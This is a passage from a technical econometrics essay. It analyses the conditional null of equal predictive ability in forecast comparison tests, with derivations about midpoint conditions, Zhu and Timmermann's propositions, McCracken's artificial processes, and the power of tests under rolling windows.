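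E[dₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = −(f2ₜ − f1ₜ)²

A correctly specified model with known parameters has a lower conditional expected squared error than any different forecast based on the same information. Under the null of equal conditional accuracy, the sum of the two forecast errors must therefore be unpredictable, but neither error can be unpredictable by itself unless the forecasts always coincide.

The error of the simple average of the two forecasts is half the sum of their errors. When the forecasts differ, the conditional null is therefore equivalent to this average being the best possible forecast under squared error, given the information set. Changing the weights or adding any other variable in that set would not improve it. An analyst could check this directly by regressing the average's error on variables known at the forecast date.

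This equivalence fits awkwardly with the problem that motivated Giacomini and White, where a forecaster must choose between two methods. Under the null, the forecaster has no reason to prefer either forecast but does have a reason to average them. With forecasts of 2 and 3 and a conditional mean of 2.5, the average's expected squared error is 0.25 lower than either forecast's. Failing to reject the null is not evidence for averaging, however, since the test may have lacked the power to detect a difference.

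The null concerns the expected size of the losses, so one forecast may still be closer to the outcome most of the time. Giacomini and White's interpretation, that the forecaster cannot predict which forecast will be more accurate, is therefore not strictly correct. The lower forecast is closer whenever the outcome falls below the midpoint of the two forecasts, which under the null is the conditional mean. In a distribution with a long right tail, outcomes fall below the mean more than half the time. With an exponential distribution, for example, the lower forecast is closer in 63% of periods, but the higher forecast is closer by larger margins, on average, in the other 37%.

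Finally, the condition determines the form of the loss differential. Let uₜ₊₁ = yₜ₊₁ − μₜ be the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. When the midpoint condition holds, the sum of the errors is 2uₜ₊₁, so

dₜ₊₁ = 2(f2ₜ − f1ₜ)uₜ₊₁

The loss differential is then an unpredictable shock multiplied by a known gap.

### Three banks cannot all tie

McCracken illustrates how narrow the null is with monthly forecasts of US inflation from Morgan Stanley, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs. If Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan have equal conditional accuracy, expected inflation must be the average of their two forecasts in every month. If Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs also have equal conditional accuracy, expected inflation must also be the average of their two forecasts. Both conditions can hold only if J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs always issue the same forecast.

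Suppose Morgan Stanley forecasts 0.1% and J.P. Morgan 0.3%. If their expected squared errors are equal, expected inflation is 0.2%. Goldman Sachs can then match their expected accuracy only by forecasting 0.1% or 0.3%, which duplicates one of their forecasts. A forecast of 0.25% would be better than both, and a forecast of 0.4% would be worse. McCracken's conclusion that J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs must always agree assumes that Morgan Stanley differs from both. Without that assumption, at least two of the three must agree each month, but the pair can change from month to month.

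The problem gets worse with more forecasters. If ten banks always issue ten different forecasts, there are 45 pairs to compare. Each bank can have the same conditional accuracy as at most one other, the one whose forecast is equally far from the conditional mean on the opposite side. The conditional null can therefore be true for at most five pairs and is false for at least 40. A joint null of equal conditional accuracy across three or more methods, like the one in Borup and Thyrsgaard's extension of the test, cannot hold under squared error and the full information set if the forecasts always differ.

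Ties on average have no such limit. For two forecasts to have the same average accuracy, their squared distances from the conditional mean need only have the same expectation:

E[(μₜ − f1ₜ)²] = E[(μₜ − f2ₜ)²]

Suppose that each month one of three banks forecasts the conditional mean, another forecasts 0.1 points above it and the third forecasts 0.3 points above it, with the banks assigned to these positions at random. Each bank's expected squared distance from the conditional mean is (0 + 0.01 + 0.09)/3 ≈ 0.033, so all three are equally accurate on average. Yet no pair satisfies the conditional null in any month, because the forecasts differ and none is below the conditional mean. The same construction works for any number of banks. McCracken can accordingly easily imagine that all three research teams are equally accurate on average, but considers the conditional null so unlikely that testing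 it seems strange.

One could reply that few precise null hypotheses are exactly true, and that economists often test whether a coefficient is zero without believing it is exactly zero. McCracken accepts that a null may reasonably be false, but then wants the test to have substantial power to reject it. The bank example also differs from the usual case because most of the pairwise conditional nulls among ten different forecasts contradict one another, whereas many coefficients can be zero at once. Even if none of the 45 tests rejects, the ten banks cannot all be equally accurate in the conditional sense.

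### Other loss functions

The exact midpoint is specific to squared error, but part of the argument applies to many other loss functions. Most loss functions have a target, the forecast that minimises expected loss. For squared error the target is the conditional mean, and for absolute error it is the conditional median. Fissler and Ziegel (2017), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, discuss order-sensitivity, the property that a forecast lying between the target and another forecast has the lower expected loss of the two. Under weak regularity conditions, every loss function with a unique target has this property when the forecast is a single number.

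Order-sensitivity is enough to rule out a tie among three different forecasts. Expected loss rises as a forecast moves away from the target in either direction, so two different forecasts on the same side of the target cannot tie. A forecast equal to the target has a lower expected loss than any other, so at most two different forecasts can tie, one on each side. Under absolute error, for example, the three banks still cannot all tie if their forecasts all differ, provided the conditional median is unique.

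The midpoint condition also holds for other loss functions that depend only on the size of the error and grow with it, provided the outcome's conditional density is symmetric around μₜ and falls steadily on both sides. By symmetry, two forecasts equally far from μₜ have the same expected loss. As a forecast moves away from μₜ, the outcome becomes less likely to fall within any given distance of it, so the forecast's expected loss rises. Two different forecasts therefore have equal expected loss if and only if μₜ is their midpoint. With normally distributed shocks, the condition holds for absolute error as well as squared error.

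For some loss functions, it matters that the distribution has a single peak. Suppose the outcome is close to either −5 or 5 with equal probability, and the loss is the squared error capped at 1. Forecasts of 4.5 and 5.5 have almost the same expected loss, about 0.625, although both are far above the centre of the distribution, which is 0. Such a distribution would be unusual for monthly inflation, but it might describe an exchange rate before a possible devaluation.

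Skewness is a more common problem. Under absolute error, forecasts f1 < f2 tie when the conditional distribution function, the probability that the outcome is at or below a given value, averages one half over the interval between them. For an exponential outcome with mean 1 and median 0.69, forecasts of 0 and 1.59 tie, although their midpoint, 0.80, is neither the mean nor the median. Under squared error, the higher forecast's expected loss is lower by 0.65.

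For forecasts of the median, no change of loss function restores the midpoint rule in general. Fissler and Ziegel show that a loss function can give the same expected loss to any two forecasts equally far from the median only if every conditional distribution is symmetric around its median. For other quantiles, such as the 5% quantile that banks use to measure the risk of large losses, they prove under mild conditions that no loss function has this property. They credit Savage with showing in 1971 that squared error is essentially the only one that has it when the target is the mean.

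Under an asymmetric loss function, whether two forecasts tie can also depend on volatility. Suppose the outcome is normal with conditional variance s², and the loss is linex with α = 1, which penalises forecasts that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. Forecasts of 2 and 3 then tie when the conditional mean μₜ equals 2.46 − s²/2. This is 2.33 when the variance is 0.25, and 1.96, below both forecasts, when the variance is 1. A change in volatility alone can therefore make one forecast better than the other, which cannot happen under squared error.

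There is a wider class of loss functions for which only the conditional mean matters. These are the Bregman losses, which have the form

L(y, f) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f)

where φ is a strictly convex function with slope φ′. Choosing φ(y) = y² gives squared error. The term φ(y) cancels from the loss differential, and the rest is linear in the outcome, so exactly one value of μₜ makes two different forecasts tie. It always lies between them but need not be the midpoint. Choosing φ(y) = −ln y gives a loss that is popular for volatility forecasts, y/f − ln(y/f) − 1. Under this loss, forecasts of 2 and 3 tie at a conditional mean of 2.43.

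Under squared error, the expected loss differential depends on the outcome only through its conditional mean, which is useful when the outcome is measured with error, as GDP growth is. If the measured value has the same conditional mean as the true value, using it instead leaves the expected loss differential unchanged under any Bregman loss. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* proves that no other loss function with a unique target guarantees this. Under absolute error, for example, measurement noise can shift the median of a skewed outcome and so create or remove equality in expected loss. The paper's simulations show that tests using a non-Bregman loss can have the wrong size, and that the distortion grows with the sample size.

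## Why estimated forecasts violate the condition: the proofs

An estimated forecast depends on the errors in its parameters, but the conditional mean of the outcome usually does not. The midpoint of two such forecasts therefore continues to differ from the conditional mean, even when the forecasts are equally accurate on average.

### A tie that holds only on average

The example is again the process yₜ₊₁ = c + εₜ₊₁ with σ = 1. Forecast 1 is the mean of the latest m outcomes, ȳₜ, and forecast 2 is zero. The two are equally accurate on average if c = 1/√m. McCracken used this pair in simulations in 2019, Zhu and Timmermann analysed it in 2020, and the simulations in *ForeComp* also use it. With m = 25, the true mean c is 0.2 and both forecasts have an expected squared error of 1.04.

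As before, let aₜ be the average of the latest m shocks, so that ȳₜ = c + aₜ. The loss differential is

dₜ₊₁ = (εₜ₊₁ − aₜ)² − (εₜ₊₁ + c)² = aₜ² − c² − 2ȳₜεₜ₊₁

Nobody can predict the last term, because it contains the next shock. The rest is fixed at date t, so for m = 25

E[dₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = (ȳₜ − 0.2)² − 0.04

If the rolling mean is 0.3, the conditional expectation is −0.03 and forecast 1 is better. If the rolling mean is 0.5, it is +0.05 and forecast 2 is better, because 0.5 is further from the true mean than zero is. The conditional expectation uses the true distribution of the outcome, so it depends on c, which a real forecaster would not know.

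The two forecasts have equal conditional predictive ability only when the rolling mean is 0, where the forecasts coincide, or 0.4, where their midpoint is 0.2. If the shocks have a continuous distribution, so does the rolling mean, and it equals either value with probability zero. The conditional null therefore fails at every date, with probability one.

With normal shocks, the rolling mean lies between 0 and 0.4 on 68% of dates, and forecast 1 is then better by 0.028 on average. On the other 32%, forecast 2 is better by 0.061 on average. Someone who knew c and always chose the better forecast would have an expected squared error of about 1.021. Averaging the two forecasts does slightly better, at 1.020, and does not require knowing c.

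The unconditional null holds only when c is exactly 0.2 or −0.2, but no value of c satisfies the conditional null, because the rolling mean would have to equal 0 or 2c at every date.

The argument needs a continuous distribution. Suppose each shock is a coin toss worth +1 or −1. With m = 25, the rolling mean is exactly 0 or 0.4 on 19% of dates, so the null holds on those dates and fails on the rest. With m = 1 and a true mean of 1, the null holds at every date. Every outcome is then 0 or 2, and forecast 1 repeats the latest outcome. After a 0 the two forecasts coincide, and after a 2 their midpoint equals the true mean. Economic data are rounded, so exact ties can occur in practice, but they should be very rare with a window of realistic length and several estimated coefficients.

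### Data older than the estimation window

Zhu and Timmermann's Proposition 2 concerns two forecasts that always differ and use only data from inside a rolling window. If the conditional mean of the outcome sometimes depends on data from before the window, the conditional null is false. The proposition involves no estimation error.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose that the null is true. The conditional mean must then be the average of the two forecasts.
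2. Both forecasts depend only on data in the window, so their average does too.
3. The conditional mean therefore depends only on data in the window, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof is correct. It holds however the forecaster turns the data into forecasts, whether by least squares or machine learning, and does not require the process to be stationary. The window in the proposition runs from date t − m to date t, which gives the m + 1 dates needed to regress m outcomes on the previous period's predictors.

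To escape this result, a process must satisfy what Zhu and Timmermann call finite dependence, meaning that its conditional mean depends only on data in the window. Many standard models do not. A simple example is the moving-average process yₜ₊₁ = εₜ₊₁ + 0.5εₜ, whose conditional mean is 0.5εₜ. Forecasters do not observe the shock εₜ and have to work it out from past outcomes, which gives

E[yₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = 0.5yₜ − 0.25yₜ₋₁ + 0.125yₜ₋₂ − …

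The weights halve at each step but never reach zero, so every finite window omits terms with nonzero weight. Zhu and Timmermann also list models that combine autoregressive and moving-average terms, models with unobserved components, and GARCH-in-mean models, in which volatility depends on its own past and affects the mean.

McCracken summarises the proposition as ruling out the null when one of the models is not "finite order Markov", meaning that no fixed number of recent observations determines its predictions. Strictly, the restriction applies to the outcome rather than to the models, and only at the horizon being forecast. The moving-average process above violates finite dependence one period ahead. Its conditional mean two periods ahead is always zero, whatever the data, so Proposition 2 does not apply at that horizon.

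Proposition 2 also does not cover expanding windows, since those forecasts use the whole past, or the running example, where the conditional mean is a constant and finite dependence holds trivially. Zhu and Timmermann need other arguments to show that estimation error violates the null, and they give two for regression models.

### Nested regressions

Proposition 3 uses the regression yₜ₊₁ = α + βxₜ + εₜ₊₁, with independent normal shocks and predictor values that Zhu and Timmermann treat as fixed. Both coefficients are estimated by least squares in the larger model, and only the intercept is estimated in the smaller one, in each case from the latest m observations. The proposition gives a parameter value at which the expected loss differentials sum to zero over the evaluation period, and Zhu and Timmermann conclude that the loss differential is still not a martingale difference sequence.

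However, the formula and the proof concern a different pair of models. The smaller model in the proof has a slope but no intercept, and the formula gives the intercept size at which omitting the intercept harms the forecast as much as estimating it does. The sums also run over all data to date, so the window is expanding rather than rolling. Both the 2020 paper and the 2022 revision contain this mismatch.

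With an expanding window, unconditional expectations are usually enough to show that the condition fails. Estimation error shrinks as data accumulate, so if the two models have equal total expected loss, the smaller model will usually have the lower expected loss at early dates and the larger model at later ones. The loss difference then has a nonzero expectation at some dates, whereas a martingale difference sequence must have an expectation of zero at every date.

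The conclusion also holds for the models that Zhu and Timmermann describe, though it takes a separate calculation. Let ȳₜ and x̄ₜ be the means of the outcomes and their predictors in the rolling window, bₜ the estimated slope, and aₜ the average shock. The forecasts are

f1ₜ = ȳₜ + bₜ(xₜ − x̄ₜ)  and  f2ₜ = ȳₜ

Setting their midpoint equal to the true conditional mean, α + βxₜ, and rearranging gives

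2aₜ + (bₜ − β)(xₜ − x̄ₜ) = β(xₜ − x̄ₜ)

The left side is a weighted sum of past shocks, which is normally distributed with positive variance, and the right side is a fixed number, so the two are equal with probability zero. The null therefore fails on every date except those on which xₜ equals x̄ₜ and the forecasts coincide. This is stronger than the proposition, which states only that the null fails with positive probability.

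In this set-up, the two forecasts are equally accurate on average at date t if β² = σ²/Sₜ, where Sₜ is the sum of squared deviations of the predictor from its mean in the window. The right side is the sampling variance of bₜ, so a tie requires the true slope to be exactly one standard error from zero. The same is true in the running example, where 0.2 is the standard error of a mean of 25 outcomes. Such ties arise when the extra coefficient is too small to estimate well from the window, which is also when estimation error most affects which forecast is better.

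### Non-nested regressions

In Proposition 4, the outcome depends on two predictors and each model uses only one of them:

yₜ₊₁ = β1x1ₜ + β2x2ₜ + εₜ₊₁,  f1ₜ = b1ₜx1ₜ,  f2ₜ = b2ₜx2ₜ

Part 1 supposes that the forecasters know β1 and β2. The true conditional mean is then the sum of the two forecasts, whereas the null requires it to be their average. A sum equals an average only when both are zero, so the null fails unless the two forecasts always cancel. Substituting the sum into the formula for the expected loss differential gives

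E[dₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = (β2x2ₜ)² − (β1x1ₜ)²

At each date, the forecast further from zero is the better one. If β1 = β2 = 1, x1ₜ = 1 and x2ₜ = 2, the forecasts are 1 and 2, but the conditional mean is 3 and the expected loss differential is 3 in favour of forecast 2. *Monitoring Forecasting Performance*, an earlier paper by Timmermann and Zhu, suggests the lagged difference between the squared forecasts as a test function. This can work if the squared predictors are persistent, because the expected loss differential equals the current difference between the squared forecasts.

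Using β1 and β2 here is a small problem when the predictors are correlated. A regression on x1 alone then does not converge to β1, because x1 picks up part of the effect of x2. If both predictors have mean zero and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the two regressions converge to β1 + ρβ2 and β2 + ρβ1. The midpoint condition then requires ρβ2 = β1 and ρβ1 = β2. Unless the predictors are perfectly correlated, this holds only if both coefficients are zero. The conclusion therefore still holds, but the condition fails because each model omits a relevant predictor, which more data would not fix.

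Part 2 brings estimation error back, for any estimates that use data available at date t. Zhu and Timmermann assume that the forecasts always differ and that

2(β1x1ₜ + β2x2ₜ) = b1ₜx1ₜ + b2ₜx2ₜ

does not hold with probability one. But dividing this equation by 2 gives the midpoint condition. Part 2 thus assumes that the midpoint condition sometimes fails and concludes that the null is false, which is just the equivalence from the previous section applied to two regressions. The question is whether estimated coefficients could satisfy the equation, and the proof does not address it.

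For least squares, the gap is easy to fill when the shocks are continuous and independent of the predictors. Given the predictors, the left side of the equation is a fixed number, and the right side is a fixed number plus a weighted sum of past shocks. The two sides are therefore equal with probability zero unless every weight is zero. If the forecasts differ, that can happen only when the two predictors are exactly proportional throughout the window.

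This reasoning does not cover a predictor that is itself a past outcome, because past shocks then affect the predictor too. The 2022 revision adds a lemma for that case. In the lemma, the outcome follows an autoregression (its conditional mean is a weighted sum of its latest q values), and both forecasts use the same lags with estimated weights. Zhu and Timmermann prove that the null is false if the sum of the two sets of estimates can still vary once the latest q outcomes are known.

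Suppose two histories have the same latest q outcomes but different earlier ones. The true conditional mean is the same in both. If the window is longer than q, the earlier outcomes change the estimates and so normally the midpoint. When the midpoint differs between the histories, it can equal the conditional mean in at most one of them. The lemma has an exception for estimates that the latest q outcomes completely determine, and McCracken's example of a process that satisfies the null falls under this exception.

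### How large the violations are

All these results concern exact equality, so they do not show whether a violation is large or too small for any test to detect. The two general causes, old data and estimation error, produce violations that differ enormously in size.

With m = 25 and the moving-average process with coefficient 0.5 and shocks of variance 1, the first outcome outside the window has a weight of size 0.5²⁶, or about 0.000000015, in the formula for the conditional mean. If the shocks are normal, the best forecast from the latest 25 outcomes has an expected squared error about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ higher than that of the best forecast from the whole past. Even with an ideal test function, detecting a violation of that size with 80% power would take almost 50 quadrillion forecasts. Estimating the coefficient from the same 25 outcomes, by contrast, raises the expected squared error by roughly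 1/m = 0.04.

Old data matter more when a process has a long memory relative to the window. With a coefficient of 0.95, the loss from ignoring outcomes before the latest 25 is about 0.007, which is no longer negligible beside the loss of 0.04 from estimating a coefficient. With m = 100, the first loss falls to 0.000003, while the second falls only to 0.01. For fractionally integrated processes, whose dependence fades very slowly, the loss from ignoring old data shrinks only in proportion to 1/m, as the estimation loss does, but Giacomini and White's mixing assumption excludes those processes. In most applications, then, Proposition 2 describes a real but tiny violation, and estimation error is the more serious problem.

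Omitted predictors can matter more than either. Suppose that β1 = β2 = 0.3 in the non-nested example and that the predictors are independent and standard normal. The forecasts are equally accurate on average, but the conditional expected loss differential has a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.057 in the running example with m = 25. This standard deviation stays at 0.18 however long the window is. Rejecting the null for this reason is useful because it shows that each model lacks information that the other has.

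The running example shows how a longer window affects estimation error. With normal shocks, the conditional expected loss differential equals (Z² − 1)/m, where Z is a standard normal variable. The table shows how its average absolute value changes with m when the true mean is 1/√m for every m. It also shows the share of the loss differential's variance that is predictable, and roughly how many forecasts a 5% test would need for 80% power. That number assumes the best possible test function, which an analyst would not know in practice.

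| Window m | True mean | Average size of the expected differential | Predictable share of variance | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.039 | 1.0% | 390 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.25% | 1,600 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.06% | 6,300 |

The violation shrinks as m grows, but the loss differential also becomes less noisy, so the number of forecasts, n, needed to detect the violation rises only in proportion to m. With m = 120 and n = 100, even the best test function would raise the rejection rate only from 5% to about 10%. An analyst with samples like these will rarely detect that estimation error has made the null false.

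In the table, the true mean moves closer to zero as the window grows, which keeps the two forecasts equally accurate on average. If the true mean instead stays at 0.2, forecast 1 is better on average, by 0.03 at m = 100 and by almost 0.04 in a very long window, so the unconditional null fails as well. If the true mean is zero, the conditional expected loss differential is ȳₜ², which averages 1/m and always favours forecast 2. This differential disappears in the limit only because the two forecasts become identical, which is the degenerate case for nested models.

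Giacomini and White avoid that degeneracy by holding m fixed, but the violation remains. In the running example, a test with a suitable test function would reject with near certainty for any window length once n was large enough.

### From "cannot be valid" to "fails in many situations"

Zhu and Timmermann's paper has two versions, and the claim is weaker in the later one. In the abstract of June 2020, they wrote that the null "cannot be valid under a rolling window estimation scheme". In the August 2022 version, they called it "a condition that fails in many situations". The revision keeps Propositions 2 to 4 and adds the lemma on autoregressions and two examples, suggested by a referee, in which the null is true.

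The change was necessary because the propositions did not support the word "cannot". Proposition 2 requires dependence on data from before the window, Propositions 3 and 4 treat particular regressions, and part 2 of Proposition 4 rules out the exceptional case by assumption. Together with the repairs above, they support the narrower claim that the null fails when the midpoint of the forecasts varies with estimation error and the conditional mean of the outcome does not vary with it in the same way. This condition holds in most models that economists take seriously. Zhu and Timmermann call it "quite unnatural" for the process that generates the data to depend on someone's estimation scheme.

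Timmermann and Zhu also changed their view. In the earlier paper, they treated the conditional null as an ordinary testable hypothesis and recommended lagged loss differentials as test functions, partly because these can pick up persistent estimation error. That reason is already close to the later critique, since the null is false if estimation error helps to predict the loss differential.

The closest thing to a reply is McCracken's December 2020 working paper, in which he thanks Giacomini for comments. He constructs processes for which the null holds with an estimated parameter, which disproves the original claim. But he agrees with most of the criticism and describes the environments in which he could make the null hold as "very limited and unusual".

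## Artificial processes for which the conditional null holds

The conditional null can hold with an estimated parameter if the outcome depends on the forecaster's estimates in a specific way. McCracken proved this in December 2020 by constructing two such processes, one for a rolling window and one for a fixed window. His 2019 paper had already used both in simulations. It also gives the general construction, in which one first chooses the two forecasting methods and then sets the outcome equal to the midpoint of their forecasts plus an unpredictable shock.

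### The rolling-window process

McCracken compares the mean of the latest m outcomes, ȳₜ, with a forecast that is always zero. If the outcome is the monthly change in an exchange rate, for example, the zero forecast predicts no change and the rolling mean extrapolates the recent trend. The outcome is an autoregression on its last m values, each with the coefficient 1/(2m):

yₜ₊₁ = (yₜ + yₜ₋₁ + … + yₜ₋ₘ₊₁)/(2m) + εₜ₊₁

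With m = 4, every coefficient is 1/8, so the conditional mean is the sum of the latest four outcomes divided by 8. The rolling mean is the same sum divided by 4. The conditional mean is therefore half the rolling mean, midway between it and zero.

Suppose the latest four outcomes, newest first, are 1.0, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.8. Their sum is 2.0, so the forecasts are 0.5 and 0 and the conditional mean is 0.25. With the rolling mean as forecast 1, the loss differential is

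dₜ₊₁ = (yₜ₊₁ − ȳₜ)² − y²ₜ₊₁ = −2ȳₜεₜ₊₁

and its conditional expectation is zero at every date, whatever the past outcomes were.

The process is also stationary, because its coefficients are positive and sum to 1/2. If the shocks stopped, each new outcome would be at most half the size of the largest of the previous four. The effect of any past shock therefore shrinks by at least half every four periods, or every m periods in general.

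The long-run mean of the process is zero, so a nonzero rolling mean is entirely estimation error. Zhu and Timmermann objected that the null requires the conditional mean of the outcome to depend on past estimation errors, and here it equals half the current estimation error. The rolling mean is still as accurate as a forecast of zero, because the outcomes are positively correlated and the expected outcome next period is higher when the rolling mean is high. With σ = 1 and m = 4, both forecasts have an expected squared error of 1.11. A forecaster who knew the process would use half the rolling mean and reduce this to 1.00.

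### What happens with a different window

Suppose the same process generates the data, but the forecaster averages the latest five outcomes instead of four. The midpoint of the two forecasts is the sum of the latest five outcomes divided by 10, while the conditional mean is still the sum of the latest four divided by 8. These are equal only if the fifth outcome equals the mean of the other four, which has probability zero when the shocks are continuous.

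In the example, the latest four outcomes average 0.5. If the fifth most recent outcome was 1.5, the rolling mean is 0.7 and the expected loss differential is 0.14 in favour of the zero forecast. If it was −0.5, the rolling mean is 0.3 and the differential is 0.06 in favour of the rolling mean. The forecaster's average includes an old observation that is irrelevant, so anyone who knows its value can tell which forecast has the lower expected loss.

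The two forecasts remain equally accurate on average in this case, so the five-observation window violates the conditional null but not the unconditional one. A three-observation window violates both, because the mean of three outcomes is noisier, which makes the zero forecast better by 0.07 on average.

With longer windows, a mismatch of one observation still makes the null false, but the loss differential is barely predictable. If the process has m = 120 and the forecaster uses 121 months, the predictable share of the loss differential's variance is about 0.002%. Even with the best possible test function, a 5% test would need about 460,000 forecasts for 80% power. With m = 4 and a window of five, the same test would need about 700.

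### Fixed windows and longer horizons

With a fixed window, the forecaster estimates the mean once, from the first m outcomes, and uses it for every later forecast. McCracken's process for this case sets every later outcome to half that initial mean plus a new shock:

yₜ = ½ȳₘ + εₜ for t > m

If the first four outcomes average 1, the forecasts stay at 1 and 0, and all later outcomes fluctuate around 0.5. McCracken generates the first m outcomes as shocks multiplied by 2, but the null does not require this because it restricts only what happens after the estimation window ends.

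The fixed-window process is odder than the rolling one because chance variation in the first few observations shifts all later outcomes. With McCracken's choice of initial outcomes and m = 4, any two later outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, no matter how far apart they are. This violates Giacomini and White's mixing assumption, which requires dependence to fade over time. The one-step test with a constant test function still works because the loss differential is −2ȳₘεₜ₊₁ and the size of ȳₘ cancels from the statistic. McCracken knew of no applied study that tests the conditional null with a fixed window, so this version is mainly of theoretical interest.

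For forecasts k periods ahead, McCracken delays the influence of the rolling mean by k periods and lets the shocks overlap. With m = 4 and k = 3, the process is

yₜ₊₃ = (yₜ + yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₂ + yₜ₋₃)/8 + εₜ₊₃ + θ1εₜ₊₂ + θ2εₜ₊₁

where θ1 and θ2 are fixed weights. All three shocks arrive after date t, so their conditional expectation is zero and the conditional mean is again half the rolling mean. The fixed-window version adds the same kind of overlapping shocks to ½ȳₘ.

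The three-period process combines autoregressive and moving-average terms, but Proposition 2 does not rule it out, because the proposition restricts the process only at the forecast horizon. The conditional mean three periods ahead depends only on the four outcomes in the window. The conditional mean one period ahead also depends on older outcomes and the latest shocks, so the null is false for one-period forecasts of the same series.

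### Reconciling "cannot hold" with "can exist"

Zhu and Timmermann conclude in their June 2020 version that the null "cannot hold with estimated parameters", regardless of the estimation scheme. The rolling process, which McCracken had described a year earlier, is a counterexample. The same construction even works for an expanding window if the conditional mean is always half the average of all past outcomes, but the two forecasts then converge and Giacomini and White's theory does not apply.

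The formal propositions survive, because McCracken's process does not meet their conditions:

- Proposition 1, the equivalence between the null and the midpoint condition, is what McCracken's proof relies on.
- Proposition 2 does not apply, because the conditional mean in the rolling process uses exactly the outcomes in the window. Its reasoning does rule out the null for a forecaster who averages only the latest three outcomes when the process depends on four.
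- Propositions 3 and 4 concern particular regressions on other predictors, and the rolling process is not one of them.

The overstatement begins in Zhu and Timmermann's discussion of Proposition 1. They correctly say that the midpoint condition cannot hold without finite dependence, but by the end of the same sentence they drop that qualification and say that the null "cannot hold".

The 2022 revision did not remove every such sentence. Its introduction still says the paper will demonstrate that the null "fails to be valid in the presence of estimated parameters". This conflicts with the revised conclusion, which says that one can construct examples where the condition is valid, but that it is hard to justify in many settings that interest forecasters.

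### Examples with predictors

One could object that the rolling mean in McCracken's process is hardly an estimated parameter. It estimates a long-run mean of zero, but the null holds because the rolling mean is also a predictor. An example with an estimated regression coefficient would be more convincing. McCracken reported in both papers that he had been unable to construct one for a broader class of regressions, and in 2020 he added that it was unclear whether any existed.

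The two examples in Zhu and Timmermann's revision do not settle the matter. In one, the outcome follows yₜ₊₁ = ρyₜ + εₜ₊₁, and the forecasts are (ρ − δ)yₜ and (ρ + δ)yₜ. The two forecasters' coefficients are wrong by equal and opposite amounts, such as 0.5 and 0.7 when the true coefficient is 0.6. Neither coefficient is estimated. If ρ and δ are both 1/2, the forecasts are zero and yₜ, and the example is McCracken's rolling process with m = 1.

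The other example has two predictors. The outcome is the average of their m-period moving averages plus a shock, and each forecast is one of the moving averages:

yₜ₊₁ = ½x̄1ₜ + ½x̄2ₜ + εₜ₊₁,  f1ₜ = x̄1ₜ,  f2ₜ = x̄2ₜ

Zhu and Timmermann present this as an example with estimation error, but both forecasts use a coefficient fixed at 1. If the predictors are independent with mean zero, a forecaster who regressed the outcome on either moving average would find a coefficient near 1/2 in a large sample. With coefficients of exactly 1/2, the midpoint of the forecasts would be half the conditional mean and the null would fail, so the example works only because the forecasters do not estimate the coefficients.

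McCracken's recipe does, however, extend to a regression with one estimated slope. Let xₜ be a predictor that is independent of the shocks, and let bₜ be the least-squares slope from the latest m observations, with no intercept. Compare the forecast bₜxₜ with zero, and suppose that

yₜ₊₁ = ½bₜxₜ + εₜ₊₁

The conditional mean is the midpoint of the two forecasts, so the null holds at every date. It remains to check that the process does not explode. Substituting the outcomes into the formula for the slope gives

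bₜ = ½ Σ wₛbₛ + Σ xₛεₛ₊₁ / Σ xₛ²,  with wₛ = xₛ² / Σ xₛ²

where the sums run over the m dates from t − m to t − 1. The weights wₛ are never negative and sum to 1. Each new slope is therefore half a weighted average of the previous m slopes, plus noise, and the effect of past shocks again at least halves every m periods. If xₜ is always 1, the slope is the rolling mean and the process is McCracken's.

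With several estimated coefficients, the weights become matrices and this argument for stability no longer works. McCracken's doubt may therefore still apply to the larger regressions that economists usually compare. The one-slope version is also no more realistic than the original, because it requires the predictor's true effect to always be half the forecaster's latest estimate of it.

### Why these processes are implausible

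McCracken calls his examples "strange and very unlikely to ever exist in economic data" and describes the coefficients of the rolling process as very unrealistic. He needed the examples only to prove that the null can be true and to generate data for measuring the test's size.

The main difficulty is that the process must depend on the forecaster's choices, such as the length of the estimation window. Suppose one economist estimates the mean of a series from the latest 60 months and another from the latest 120, and each compares the estimate with a forecast of zero. The conditional null can hold for both only if half the 60-month mean equals half the 120-month mean in every period. With continuous shocks these means differ, so the null is false for at least one economist, even though both use the same series and model. The same applies to a single economist who reports the test for both windows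 as a robustness check.

The horizon matters in the same way, because a process that satisfies the null for next month's outcome can violate it for the month after. In the one-period process with m = 4 and the outcomes above, the conditional mean two periods ahead is (0.25 + 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.2)/8 = 0.18, while the midpoint of the forecasts is still 0.25, so the expected loss differential is 0.07 in favour of the zero forecast.

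The least far-fetched story is probably that forecasts influence outcomes. Suppose firms expect prices to change by the average of the past m months, and the actual change is half of what they expect plus a shock. This is the rolling process, but the conditional null holds only if the fraction is exactly one half. If the fraction is λ, the expected loss differential is (1 − 2λ)ȳₜ², so the rolling mean is the better forecast at every date when λ = 0.6, and the zero forecast is better when λ = 0.4. Firms would also have to use the same window as the economist who runs the test.

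The rolling process is implausible, but an economist could not easily rule it out by looking at the data. Its autocorrelation is 1/(m + 1) at every lag from 1 to m and half that at lag m + 1. With m = 4, the values are 0.2 for four lags and then 0.1, which a long sample would reveal. With m = 120, they are 0.008 for 120 lags, or ten years of monthly data. This is too small to detect with 1,000 observations, where the standard error of a sample autocorrelation is about 0.03. The series would look like independent noise around zero, for which the conditional null is false and the zero forecast is always better.

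## Testing equal average accuracy under rolling, fixed and expanding windows

The unconditional null is much weaker than the conditional one, and it is enough for an economist who wants to know which method is better on average and does not plan to switch between them. But it allows the loss differential to be autocorrelated, and the form of the dependence differs between rolling, fixed and expanding windows.

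### Rolling windows and the plain variance

In the running example, forecast 1 is the mean of the latest m outcomes, forecast 2 is zero and aₜ is the average of the latest m shocks. With σ = 1 and a true mean of c = 1/√m, the unconditional null is true and the loss differential is

dₜ₊₁ = aₜ² − c² − 2(c + aₜ)εₜ₊₁

Two effects link the loss differential to its own past, even though the forecasts are for only one period ahead. First, the estimation error largely carries over from one month to the next, which makes loss differentials positively correlated. The second effect works in the opposite direction. Suppose the rolling mean is too high. A positive shock next month then favours forecast 1, but it also enters the window and pushes the rolling mean further from the truth, which hurts forecast 1 in the following months.

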